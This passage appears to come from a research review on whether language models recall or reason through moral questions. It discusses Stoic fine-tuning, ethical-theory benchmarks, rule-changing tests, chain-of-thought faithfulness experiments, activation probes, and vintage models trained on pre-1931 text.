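The models learned the inward-looking side of Stoicism, but no version scored above 2.19 on duty to humanity. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a gap in what small models learn in pretraining, but they tested no larger ones. The questions may also have lowered the scores. One is about managing screen time without feeling left out, which gives a Stoic little reason to mention the whole human community. Scoring some of Seneca's own letters the same way would show how much of this theme to expect.

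The scores for voice and doctrine also overlap. The score for Stoic vocabulary correlated at 0.64 to 0.82 with every doctrine score except duty to humanity (0.33). Good Stoic answers may contain both the vocabulary and the doctrine, or the judges may have given credit for doctrine whenever they saw words like *logos*. The judges ranked the models similarly, but Gemini gave an average score of 29.3 and Claude gave 20.0, so the absolute scores mean little.

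Some of the sample answers sound convincing but have faults. One trained version of Llama supports its advice with a line it attributes to Lucretius, who belonged to the rival Epicurean school and almost certainly wrote nothing of the kind. Another opens with "What a trivial concern", which imitates Epictetus's bluntness fairly well but does not help the person asking. Two versions of Qwen3 attribute the same quotation, word for word, to the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, about having power over your mind and not outside events. The quotation is popular online but does not appear in his *Meditations*, so the model probably memorised it from the web.

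People also find an imitated voice persuasive. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

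The researchers also checked for copying by running the model's answers through Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, and searching for strings of six or more words that also occurred in the training texts. Neither check suggested that the model was copying passages, but it could still have been recalling Dennett's conclusions and rewording them. Some answers got his views badly wrong, which the experts did not always notice. Most of the questions were on subjects that Dennett had written about for decades, such as free will, so the experiment hardly tested whether the model could apply his views to new subjects.

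### When the prompt supplies the theory

The companion set to MoReBench comes closer to testing application. It has thirty cases for each of five ethical theories. Each prompt names a theory and defines it in a paragraph, and the experts' criteria cover what reasoning under that theory should include. The table shows the average scores of 14 models.

| Theory | Central idea | Thinking trace | Final answer |
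| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles that everyone could act on | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Do whatever has the best consequences overall | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Follow principles nobody could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a person of good character would | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested bargainers would agree to | 56.7 | 68.8 |

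Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because academics write so much about these theories, or because post-training favours them. If the amount of writing matters even though the prompt defines the theory, the models must be relying partly on recall. But each theory came with its own cases and criteria, and some sets may have been harder. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between models but not between cases. Testing all five theories on the same thirty cases would make the comparison fairer. The gaps between theories are also smaller for some of the strongest models. For example, GPT-5's final answers scored between 76 and 81 on every theory.

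All five theories are Western. Aristotle's is the closest to Stoic and Confucian ethics, and no comparable test seems to exist for Confucianism. Writing one would be difficult, because scholars disagree about points as basic as what *yin* means in the sheep passage. The test would also need cases that the Analects doesn't cover. For instance, a man might learn that both the stepfather who raised him and the biological father he has never met have cheated on their taxes. A model would have to work out what filial piety is a response to before it could say whom he should protect.

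Famous cases are less useful for telling reasoning from recall. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests models on 27 trolley problems under ten named ethical perspectives, including egoism, altruism and obedience to the law, but a model could recall many of the verdicts from the philosophical literature.

One way to test for recall is to remove the theory's name. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave twelve models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave the conclusion and asked for the premises. The models also saw the relevant paragraph, with or without the theory's name.

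If a model has all the premises of a valid argument, the conclusion follows whatever the theory is called. So a model that does better when the word "deontology" appears is probably using something it has stored about deontology. The difference between the scores with and without the name, which was small in this study, is therefore a rough measure of recall.

A small difference doesn't rule out recall, though, because the premises may reveal the theory. One sample prompt includes the premise that it isn't irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts you off from reality. This is Robert Nozick's experience machine, one of the best-known thought experiments in modern ethics. A model that has stored the argument will recognise it without being told the subject is hedonism.

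In a follow-up with newer models, Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia paragraph from the questions that ask for a conclusion. Scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.13 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the models already know these arguments. That is plausible, but a model that reasons well could also derive the conclusion from the premises alone. Removing the paragraph from the questions that ask for premises would be more revealing. Many different premises can support one conclusion, so a model that consistently gave the encyclopedia's would probably be remembering them.

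The scoring adds further uncertainty. Each score combines precision, the share of the model's claims that are correct, with coverage, the share of the correct claims that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A model that lists three conclusions when only one is correct has a precision of ⅓ and a coverage of 1, which gives a score of 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because they listed too much. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66.

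Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and its agreement with a human grader was only 0.52 on Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.52 means that they agree on 76% of judgements. The grader could also give a correct answer zero, for example when the reference answer was that deception and breaking promises are wrong and the model listed these as two separate claims. Such errors could easily hide a small effect of naming the theory.

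### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A model may have read what any well-known theory implies. A tester can avoid this by changing the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks, including arithmetic, chess and logic. In base 9, for example, 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units. A model that answers 61 has reverted to base 10. To check that the models understood the new rule, the researchers also set an easier task, such as naming the next number in base 9.

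GPT-4 and the other models did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests familiarity mattered. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and acknowledge that some of the changed tasks may also have been harder.

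Later models that reason at length before answering have not always done better. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematical problems and wrote 80 variants of classic puzzles. In one variant, the rabbits in Fibonacci's breeding puzzle are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

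To separate this failure from misreading, Jang and colleagues scored only the attempts in which the model had correctly understood the changed condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3 32B got 74% of these right with extended reasoning switched off and 38% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were 80% and 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed (70% and 69%). Reminders to take the question as written raised Qwen3 32B's score on altered competition problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, compared with 75% on the original problems.

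Smaller models have similar trouble. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 75% to 41% when it was given rules that contradicted what it had learned, such as a new order of operations. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning did too little reasoning on sums in base 7. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026, which would almost certainly get such sums right. Moral rules could still be harder for them to follow, because post-training also affects how they respond to moral questions.

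The test closest to ethics is in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025). It covers simple inferences about duty and permission, using statements that fit common sense, contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") or contain made-up words ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). The logic was the same in each case, but the content affected the models' answers, as it does people's.

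Even the best models sometimes failed to infer that an obligatory act is permitted. The wording may explain some of these failures. In one sample item, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". A careful reader could reject that inference, since "choose" suggests that you may also choose not to.

### A doctrine nobody has held

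The same method works for a whole ethical doctrine. Suppose an invented school has three rules:

1. You must grieve for a loss you could not have prevented, and must not grieve for one you could have prevented.
2. Anyone with a duty to grieve must do no paid work for seven days.
3. A promise to a sick person overrides rule 2, but nothing overrides rule 1.

The first half of rule 1 reverses Epictetus's advice about things beyond our power. In the tester's scenario, hail destroyed Ines's orchard last night, and nothing could have saved it. She has a paid job delivering medicines and has promised to bring a sick man his medicine tomorrow. The day after that, she has a paid shift in a shop. The tester asks what she should do according to the rules.

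She could not have prevented the loss, so under rule 1 she must grieve. Rule 2 then forbids both delivering the medicine and working her shift at the shop. Rule 3 lets her keep her promise to the sick man, but it doesn't cover the shop. The correct answer is therefore that she should grieve, deliver the medicine and miss the shift, and different wrong answers suggest different causes of error.

| Answer | Likely explanation |
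| --- | --- |
| The hail was beyond her control, so she should accept it calmly and do both jobs | The model has slid back to Stoicism |
| She may take time to grieve if she needs to | The model has fallen back on ordinary consolation, perhaps because of post-training |
| She should grieve and miss both jobs | The model overlooked rule 3, which is a mistake in reasoning and not a sign of recall |

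A second version of the case helps confirm the diagnosis. This time the forecast warned of hail, and Ines left her protective nets in the shed. She could have prevented the loss, so rule 1 forbids her to grieve, and rule 2 doesn't apply. Stoic advice gives the right answer here, but a model that has reverted to Stoicism will recommend calm in both versions. One that offers ordinary consolation will allow grief in both. A model that follows rule 1 will require grief in the first version and forbid it in the second.

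The tester should check separately that the model has understood the rules, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues, for instance by asking whether the rules ever require grief. The tester also needs to control for difficulty, and could do this by swapping the two halves of rule 1, so that it forbids grief over unpreventable losses as Epictetus would, or by replacing "grieve" with a made-up verb. If the model answers both versions of the case under each doctrine, all three doctrines require the same number of steps overall. Suppose the model gets 92% right with the swapped rule, 90% with the made-up verb and 70% with the original. It can clearly follow rules of this kind, and most of the roughly 20-point drop would come from the conflict with what it has learned about grief.

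The tester could also call the three rules "Stoicism" in half the trials, while telling the model to follow them exactly as written. The label is false and doesn't change what follows from the rules, so any increase in Stoic answers would come from recall. This measures the effect of a name better than the argument-reconstruction test does, because the doctrine from the model's training data and the stated rules lead to different answers.

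A model that passes can infer a verdict from premises it is given. That takes more than repeating a tradition's usual conclusions, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the premises itself. The model learns from Rule 1 that it matters whether Ines could have prevented the loss, whereas Epictetus and his teachers had to argue that what is in our power matters more than what is not.

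## What a model's stated reasons and internal activity show

Most of the tests so far compare verdicts. Models also write out reasons, and researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity while it answers. Either might seem to show directly whether the model recalled its verdict or reached it by reasoning about the case.

Reasons that a model writes after its verdict can't have produced it, because the model writes from left to right. Reasons written before the verdict could have produced it, but the verdict may already have been fixed when the model began to write them. To find out, researchers change the written reasons and check whether the verdict changes.

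### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Suppose a model reasons about the sheep case in four steps: the father kept a stray sheep, the neighbour can easily bear the loss, a son owes his father loyalty, so the son should keep quiet. A tester can cut the reasoning off after the first step and ask for a verdict, or change the second step to "the neighbour's family will go hungry", delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there. Most drastically, the tester can replace all four steps with an argument for reporting the father. If the verdict stays the same in every test, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it.

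Most measurements of this kind come from mathematics and general knowledge. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers kept only the first quarter of each model's reasoning, and nearly half of the previously correct answers stayed correct. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identifies a point in a model's reasoning after which further reasoning has little or no effect on the answer, even when the model writes that it is rechecking its work.

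If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove part of its written reasoning, the answer could have come from either memory or reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depend less on the last part of their written reasoning. It suggests that these models may have memorised the answers, or may reason internally without writing the steps down.

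Inserting an error into a model's written reasoning tests whether the model uses that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted the rest and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. Two people who checked a random sample put the figures lower, at 0%, 15% and 24%. Changing a number in a hard arithmetic problem led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

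So the model mostly ignored its written steps when the task was easy and followed them when it was hard. If the same holds in ethics, a test on easy moral questions will make the written reasoning seem to have little effect on the answers, even if it does affect answers to hard ones. Jia and Mu did not test moral questions or any model with more than 9 billion weights. A small model trained to reason at length followed the errors much less often.

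A tester also has to account for the effect of an argument's final sentence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes 500 trials in which every step of a worked solution was correct but the final sentence stated a wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer in 63% of trials and the right one in 28%. A replacement argument that ends "so the son should report him" might therefore change the verdict because of that sentence alone.

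### The same tests on moral questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on tasks that included judging whether everyday conduct is acceptable. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning either with three dots or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it.

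| Range across the five models | Everyday conduct | Logical deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in accuracy when the model reasons first (points) | −1.4 to +2.6 | −0.2 to +24.2 |
| Answers that changed without the reasoning | 0–2% | 0–20% |
| Answers that changed with opposite reasoning | 10–38% | 18–40% |

The moral answers hardly depended on the reasoning, but the items are very simple. One asks whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, which few people would need to think about.

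Harder cases gave a very different result. *MoReBench* inserted experts' opposing analyses of 30 dilemmas in place of three reasoning models' own reasoning. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of trials when the argument favoured the other option, compared with 1% to 10% when it favoured the option they had already chosen. The paper concludes that written reasoning probably does drive the answer in moral cases like these.

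The experiment shows that the models follow an argument placed in their reasoning, but it doesn't show that the arguments they produce themselves affect their answers. A model's own argument might always favour an answer that was fixed beforehand, and so never change it. The experts were also arguing for an assigned conclusion and presumably stated it, so some of the effect may come from models repeating that conclusion rather than following the argument. Removing the concluding sentences would show how much.

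Still, these models did not stick to whatever verdicts they had stored on the 30 dilemmas. That counts against rigid recall, but it isn't a sign of competence, because a competent judge who read a good argument for each side would not usually agree with whichever came last.

Switching a model's reasoning off and on is a less drastic version of the same test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* did this with 100 scenarios. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory the model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

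This looks as though reasoning mainly changes which theory a model names for a verdict reached without reasoning, but much of the difference could be ordinary instability in the named theory. Across repeated answers to the same prompt, the theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts. Some models also reasoned little, with an average of 33 tokens for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

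### Reasons given before and after a verdict

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give for their choices. The researchers wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five members, who differ in age, gender, fitness or social status.

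After reading about 100 answers, the researchers listed 16 kinds of reason. Eight are consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or what the survivors will contribute to society. The other eight are deontological and appeal to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating all lives as equal or protecting the vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the reasons in each answer and agreed fairly well with human labels (an F1 score of 0.82). The researchers then computed

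gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

which runs from −1 to 1. When models gave their verdict first and explained it afterwards, the average gap was 0.230, or about 62% consequentialist reasons. When they reasoned first, it was 0.052, or about 53%. Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before the verdict as mostly deontological, but on average it was almost evenly split.

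The verdicts also changed. In dilemmas with groups of unequal size, models that decided first saved 64% of the extra lives they could have saved, and models that reasoned first saved 79%. Choosing at random would save about half. This suggests that without written reasoning, the verdicts depended more on something other than group size. Samway and colleagues suspect learned associations with the kinds of people involved. Option labels could also have contributed, since they swayed answers in Oh and Demberg's very similar dilemmas.

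Reasoning before answering made the models' stated reasons less consequentialist, yet led them to save more lives. The way the researchers classified the reasons may partly explain this. They count "all lives are equal" as deontological, but it is a good reason to save five people over one, and models that gave this reason more often also saved more lives.

Across models, the reasons given before a verdict also predicted the share of lives saved better than the reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning written first reflects the decision more faithfully, but they note that they can't establish causality. The correlation is across whole models, so it doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular verdict.

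They also paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. The table gives the gap and the share of possible extra lives saved.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Gap | Extra lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 77% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 92% → 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 95% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 58% → 87% |
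| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 74% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 94% → 96% |

The reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons in five of the six pairs and saved more lives in all six. With so few pairs, both differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.041 and 0.043). The researchers also told the ordinary models to reason step by step but asked the reasoning models only for a decision. The two Qwen 3 pairs are the most informative because they compare the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. In these pairs, the gap rose by about 0.2 while the choices barely changed, so a model can evidently change the kind of reason it gives without changing what it recommends.

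### High-minded language and where it comes from

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, think that models have learned to sound morally mature. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma about an unaffordable drug. Each model answered under three kinds of prompt, which produced more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

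| Stage | Main kind of reason | Model responses | Typical for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas and from 5.00 to 6.00 across the models. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system which answers different problems identically isn't reasoning about them, but two responses at the same stage can differ. A philosopher who argued from rights in all six dilemmas would get the same score each time and might still reach six well-reasoned verdicts.

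A higher stage doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Confucius's reply about the sheep rests on what fathers and sons owe each other, so it would probably score at Stage 3. A model that applied Confucian ethics perfectly would score lower on this scale than one that produced a few sentences about human dignity.

Some models also showed what Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling", in which they justified a choice with Stage 5 or 6 reasons when the choice fit Stage 3 or 4 better. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, although reasons and choices matched fairly well across all the models. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not to the options they picked, because people can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to steal it, at any stage. The mismatch is therefore not good evidence that something other than the stated reasons drove the choice.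 A response that argues for one option and then picks the other would be a clearer sign of decoupling.

Kasat and colleagues infer that post-training supplies the mature language without the reasoning behind it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but the evidence for a correlation is also weak. All 13 models had been through post-training, so the study has no answers from models without it. The type of training had no significant overall effect on the models' stage scores (p = 0.065). As a partial control, the researchers cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, which they say scored lower than comparable general models. However, their table gives it an average of 5.33, above Qwen3-32B (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22).

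Pretraining could explain the language just as well. Psychology textbooks print the Heinz dilemma alongside sample answers for every stage and present Stage 6 as the highest. A model trained on them could recall both the answer and the tone. Scoring answers to unpublished dilemmas on the same six stages would help check this, as would giving the dilemmas to models before and after post-training.

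Samway and colleagues tested four models before and after the step that trains a model on people's preferences. The step had a modest effect on the kind of reasons the models gave. The gap between consequentialist and deontological reasons fell by 0.05 to 0.15 in the three larger models and rose by 0.07 in the smallest. All four models had already trained on sample answers before the first test, so the comparison leaves out the effect of that earlier training, which may be where much of the tone comes from.

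### Reading a concept from a model's activity

Stated reasons may be rhetoric, so some researchers look inside the model. At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. A linear probe looks for a direction in those numbers that separates two kinds of text. One simple method averages the activations for each kind, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

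s = v · x, where v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ might be the average activation for stories about loyalty, μ₂ the average for other stories, and x the activation for a new text. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (1, 0). A new text with activation (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 for loyalty.

A high score shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the activation while the model is answering:

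x′ = x + αv

Setting α = −1 moves the text from (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4), so it registers as less about loyalty while the rest stays the same. If the model's answer then changes, the direction has some causal influence on that answer.

Cox and colleagues used both methods on the verdict itself. They recorded the activation just before the model began its reasoning and used it to predict the final answer. On everyday conduct, their predictor scored a case that would end in "yes" above one that would end in "no" more than 99% of the time. For logical deduction the figure was lower, at 69% to 88%, which makes sense if the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

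When researchers pushed the activation towards the opposite verdict, the answer often changed, generally more often than when they pushed equally hard in unrelated directions. The stated reasons changed to match. After a push towards approval, one small model justified the new verdict by writing that "telling on people" is another name for whistleblowing and therefore commendable. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have been on the answer directly. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the same pushes hardly changed any answers.

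Probes can also detect something other than what researchers intended. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether Gemma would ignore an inserted error, correct it or follow it. At first it was right 99.9% of the time, but it had mostly learned to recognise the kind of error inserted, because the labels were faulty and varied with the kind of error. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75%. Shifting the model's internal activity along a single direction from such a probe didn't change what the model did, and even their strongest combination of eight directions changed only 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error.

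### The moral foundations study

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Yu and colleagues, is the most thorough study of this kind on moral concepts. The researchers collected more than 200 one-sentence stories for each of the five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They used the averaging method to build the directions from these stories, then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

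In models that had only been pretrained, the separation described earlier was modest. A post about authority typically scored above a comparison text about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures also come from the layer where each direction worked best.

Yu and colleagues looked for smaller components using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the direction for care was related to separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

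The researchers then pushed activations along each direction while the models rated items on a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five concerns, the score for the concern rose or fell in step with the push. Pushing along the ten most relevant features usually had a larger effect. Some pushes also shifted answers about personal values and political views in the direction psychologists would expect from research on people.

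This is strong evidence that the directions influence models' answers about moral concerns. But a questionnaire covers how much a concern matters in general. Pushing a model towards authority might make it agree with any sentence that praises authority, without affecting how it judges a soldier who refuses an unjust order. The models may also recognise which concern each item measures, as those Han and colleagues tested did.

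### Changing a concept to see whether the verdict follows

Finding a representation of loyalty inside a model doesn't show whether the model is recalling or reasoning. One model might have stored Confucius's reply about the son whose father stole a sheep, while another weighs the son's loyalty against the neighbour's loss. Both have to represent loyalty in some form, so a probe could find it in both. A more useful test is to change that representation and see whether the verdict changes in cases the model has never seen.

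Neither existing study changes a consideration and then measures the effect on verdicts about particular cases. Cox and colleagues changed verdicts on particular cases, but the direction they used represented the verdict rather than a consideration behind it. Yu and colleagues changed considerations but measured the effect on questionnaires.

To combine the two, a tester could build a direction for family ties from one set of stories and use it to weaken the model's representation of those ties in new cases. In half of these cases, a child knows about a parent's minor offence. In the other half, a doctor who has promised secrecy knows about a patient's minor offence. Suppose the model recommends silence 80% of the time in both halves before the intervention. If the intervention lowers this to 45% for the children and 77% for the doctors, the model's verdicts about the children depend on the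 family tie. If both fall to 45%, the intervention has probably just made the model more likely to recommend reporting in general. The tester should also try random directions of the same length, and stop the intervention before the model states its verdict.

Adding the sheep story in Legge's translation would test recall directly. If the model still recommended silence 80% of the time for that story, while its advice in the new family cases changed, it would probably be relying on a stored verdict for the famous case. Like the changed-fact tests, though, the new cases can't distinguish between applying a pattern and deriving an answer independently.

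## Training models with and without the ethical texts

All of these tests take a model's training as it is. Changing the training tests for independent derivation more directly. If a position was never in the data, a model that reaches it can't have recalled it, but keeping a position out of the data is hard.

### Stopping the data at a date

One way to test whether a model can reason its way to a moral position is to train it only on text written before anyone held that position. These "vintage" models have to be trained from scratch, because a model already trained on the modern web keeps what it learned there. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues built eighteen models to represent the moral views of nine centuries by training modern Llama 3 models further on old text. Those models can imitate past views, but they can't show whether a model could reach a later view without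 having seen it.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could check that model's equations against the orbit of Mercury. In ethics, a tester could check only whether the model reached a position somebody else had reached and whether its argument was sound.

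Confucius and the first Stoics lived more than two thousand years ago, and too little writing survives from before them to train a language model, so no usable cutoff date would exclude them. A cutoff can exclude modern cases. Training data that end in 1930 cannot include Foot's 1967 essay on the trolley problem or the papers that followed it. They may still include a forerunner, since the American philosopher Frank Chapman Sharp put a similar case about a railway switchman to his students in 1905.

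The closest experiment to Hassabis's test so far is very modest. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few sample programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and one model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the samples, but none could have come from the training data.

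### Three vintage models and what leaked into them

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Intended cutoff | Later material found in the model or its data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 | Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations, the division of Germany |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
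| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 Chinese books (1.28 billion characters) | 1840 | Notes by a 1924 editor, afterwords from 1914 and 1921 |

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin does better on standard tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The researchers suspect that scanning errors explain part of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

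Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. Talkie learned to converse from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar old books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated its answers, and the final round of training used its chats with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. The risk is greater for ethics than for most subjects, because a modern model may give higher ratings to answers that fit modern morals.

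In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep later knowledge out of TypewriterLM's training answers. They accepted an answer only if all its words came from a pre-1913 passage or a short list of words like "the" and "this". Later text leaked in through the pretraining data instead, because library records often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals got past the filter.

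Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the year and some accurate detail. Talkie was correct on 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it, which is fairly good evidence that little later text leaked into its training data. The better-scoring of TypewriterLM's two post-trained versions was correct on 6.2% before and 0.1% after. Its low score after the cutoff is weaker evidence, because it recalled so little of what was certainly in its training data.

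Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values may have leaked into their model and would be hard to detect. A modern attitude to married women's work could appear in any sentence, and is harder to spot than the name of a later president.

Old Chinese books are harder to date because the main digital collections don't record when they were written. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first assigned each book to whichever dynasty name appeared first in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The corpus had almost no text from the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) but thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of Qing reigns ending with the one in 1840, it continued the list with the next reign.

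For the second attempt, Liu had a language model classify most of the books by title, category and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs containing later names and dates. Liu then checked the remaining text for other signs of later writing, which had not been used in the cleaning. At least four whole books still appeared to be later than 1840, and one medical classic contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

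### Measuring a cutoff with relative surprisal

Liu also tested the cutoff on the model itself, using a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. It covers the years from 1645 to 1911 in order, so a model that stops at 1840 should find the later years harder to predict. But those years might be harder for any model, so Liu compared Lüshi with Qwen2.5 7B, a modern model that has no such cutoff:

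relative surprisal = Lüshi's surprisal per character / Qwen's surprisal per character

For events up to 1820, the result is 0.958, so Lüshi predicts the text slightly better than a modern model seven times its size. For events after 1840, the result is 1.326, which is 1.38 times the earlier figure (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). Four other modern models, measured against Qwen in the same way, have ratios between 0.99 and 1.01.

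A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a cutoff is clean. The failed first version of Lüshi had a ratio of 1.09, and so did an older model whose training data included the test book itself. Liu therefore trained smaller models, with 294 million parameters each, on different selections of text. One had only the pre-1840 books. Another also had later court records and other late works, which added just 2.7% to the data but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models predicted events before 1820 about equally well and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

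So the measure responds to which sources a model was trained on. It also puts the end of Lüshi's coverage nearer to 1820 than to 1840, because the court chronicles in its corpus stop around then. But none of Liu's tests on the model detected the late books and notes that remained in the data. They missed 2,741 modern notes, so similar tests could easily miss a few pages of Epictetus left in a training corpus.

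### The moral views of vintage models

Vintage models pick up the morals of their period, including its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the words "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them wrote a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock antisemitic figure of the time. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that their family of vintage models, Ranke-4B, reproduces the moral judgements of a period more reliably than prompted modern models, but give no figures.

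The most detailed evidence comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 participants talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral verdicts. People tend to think that morals have declined. Before the conversation, participants rated how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty at about 5.5 out of 7. Among those who talked with Talkie, the rating fell to 4.66, and their belief in moral decline weakened by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group.

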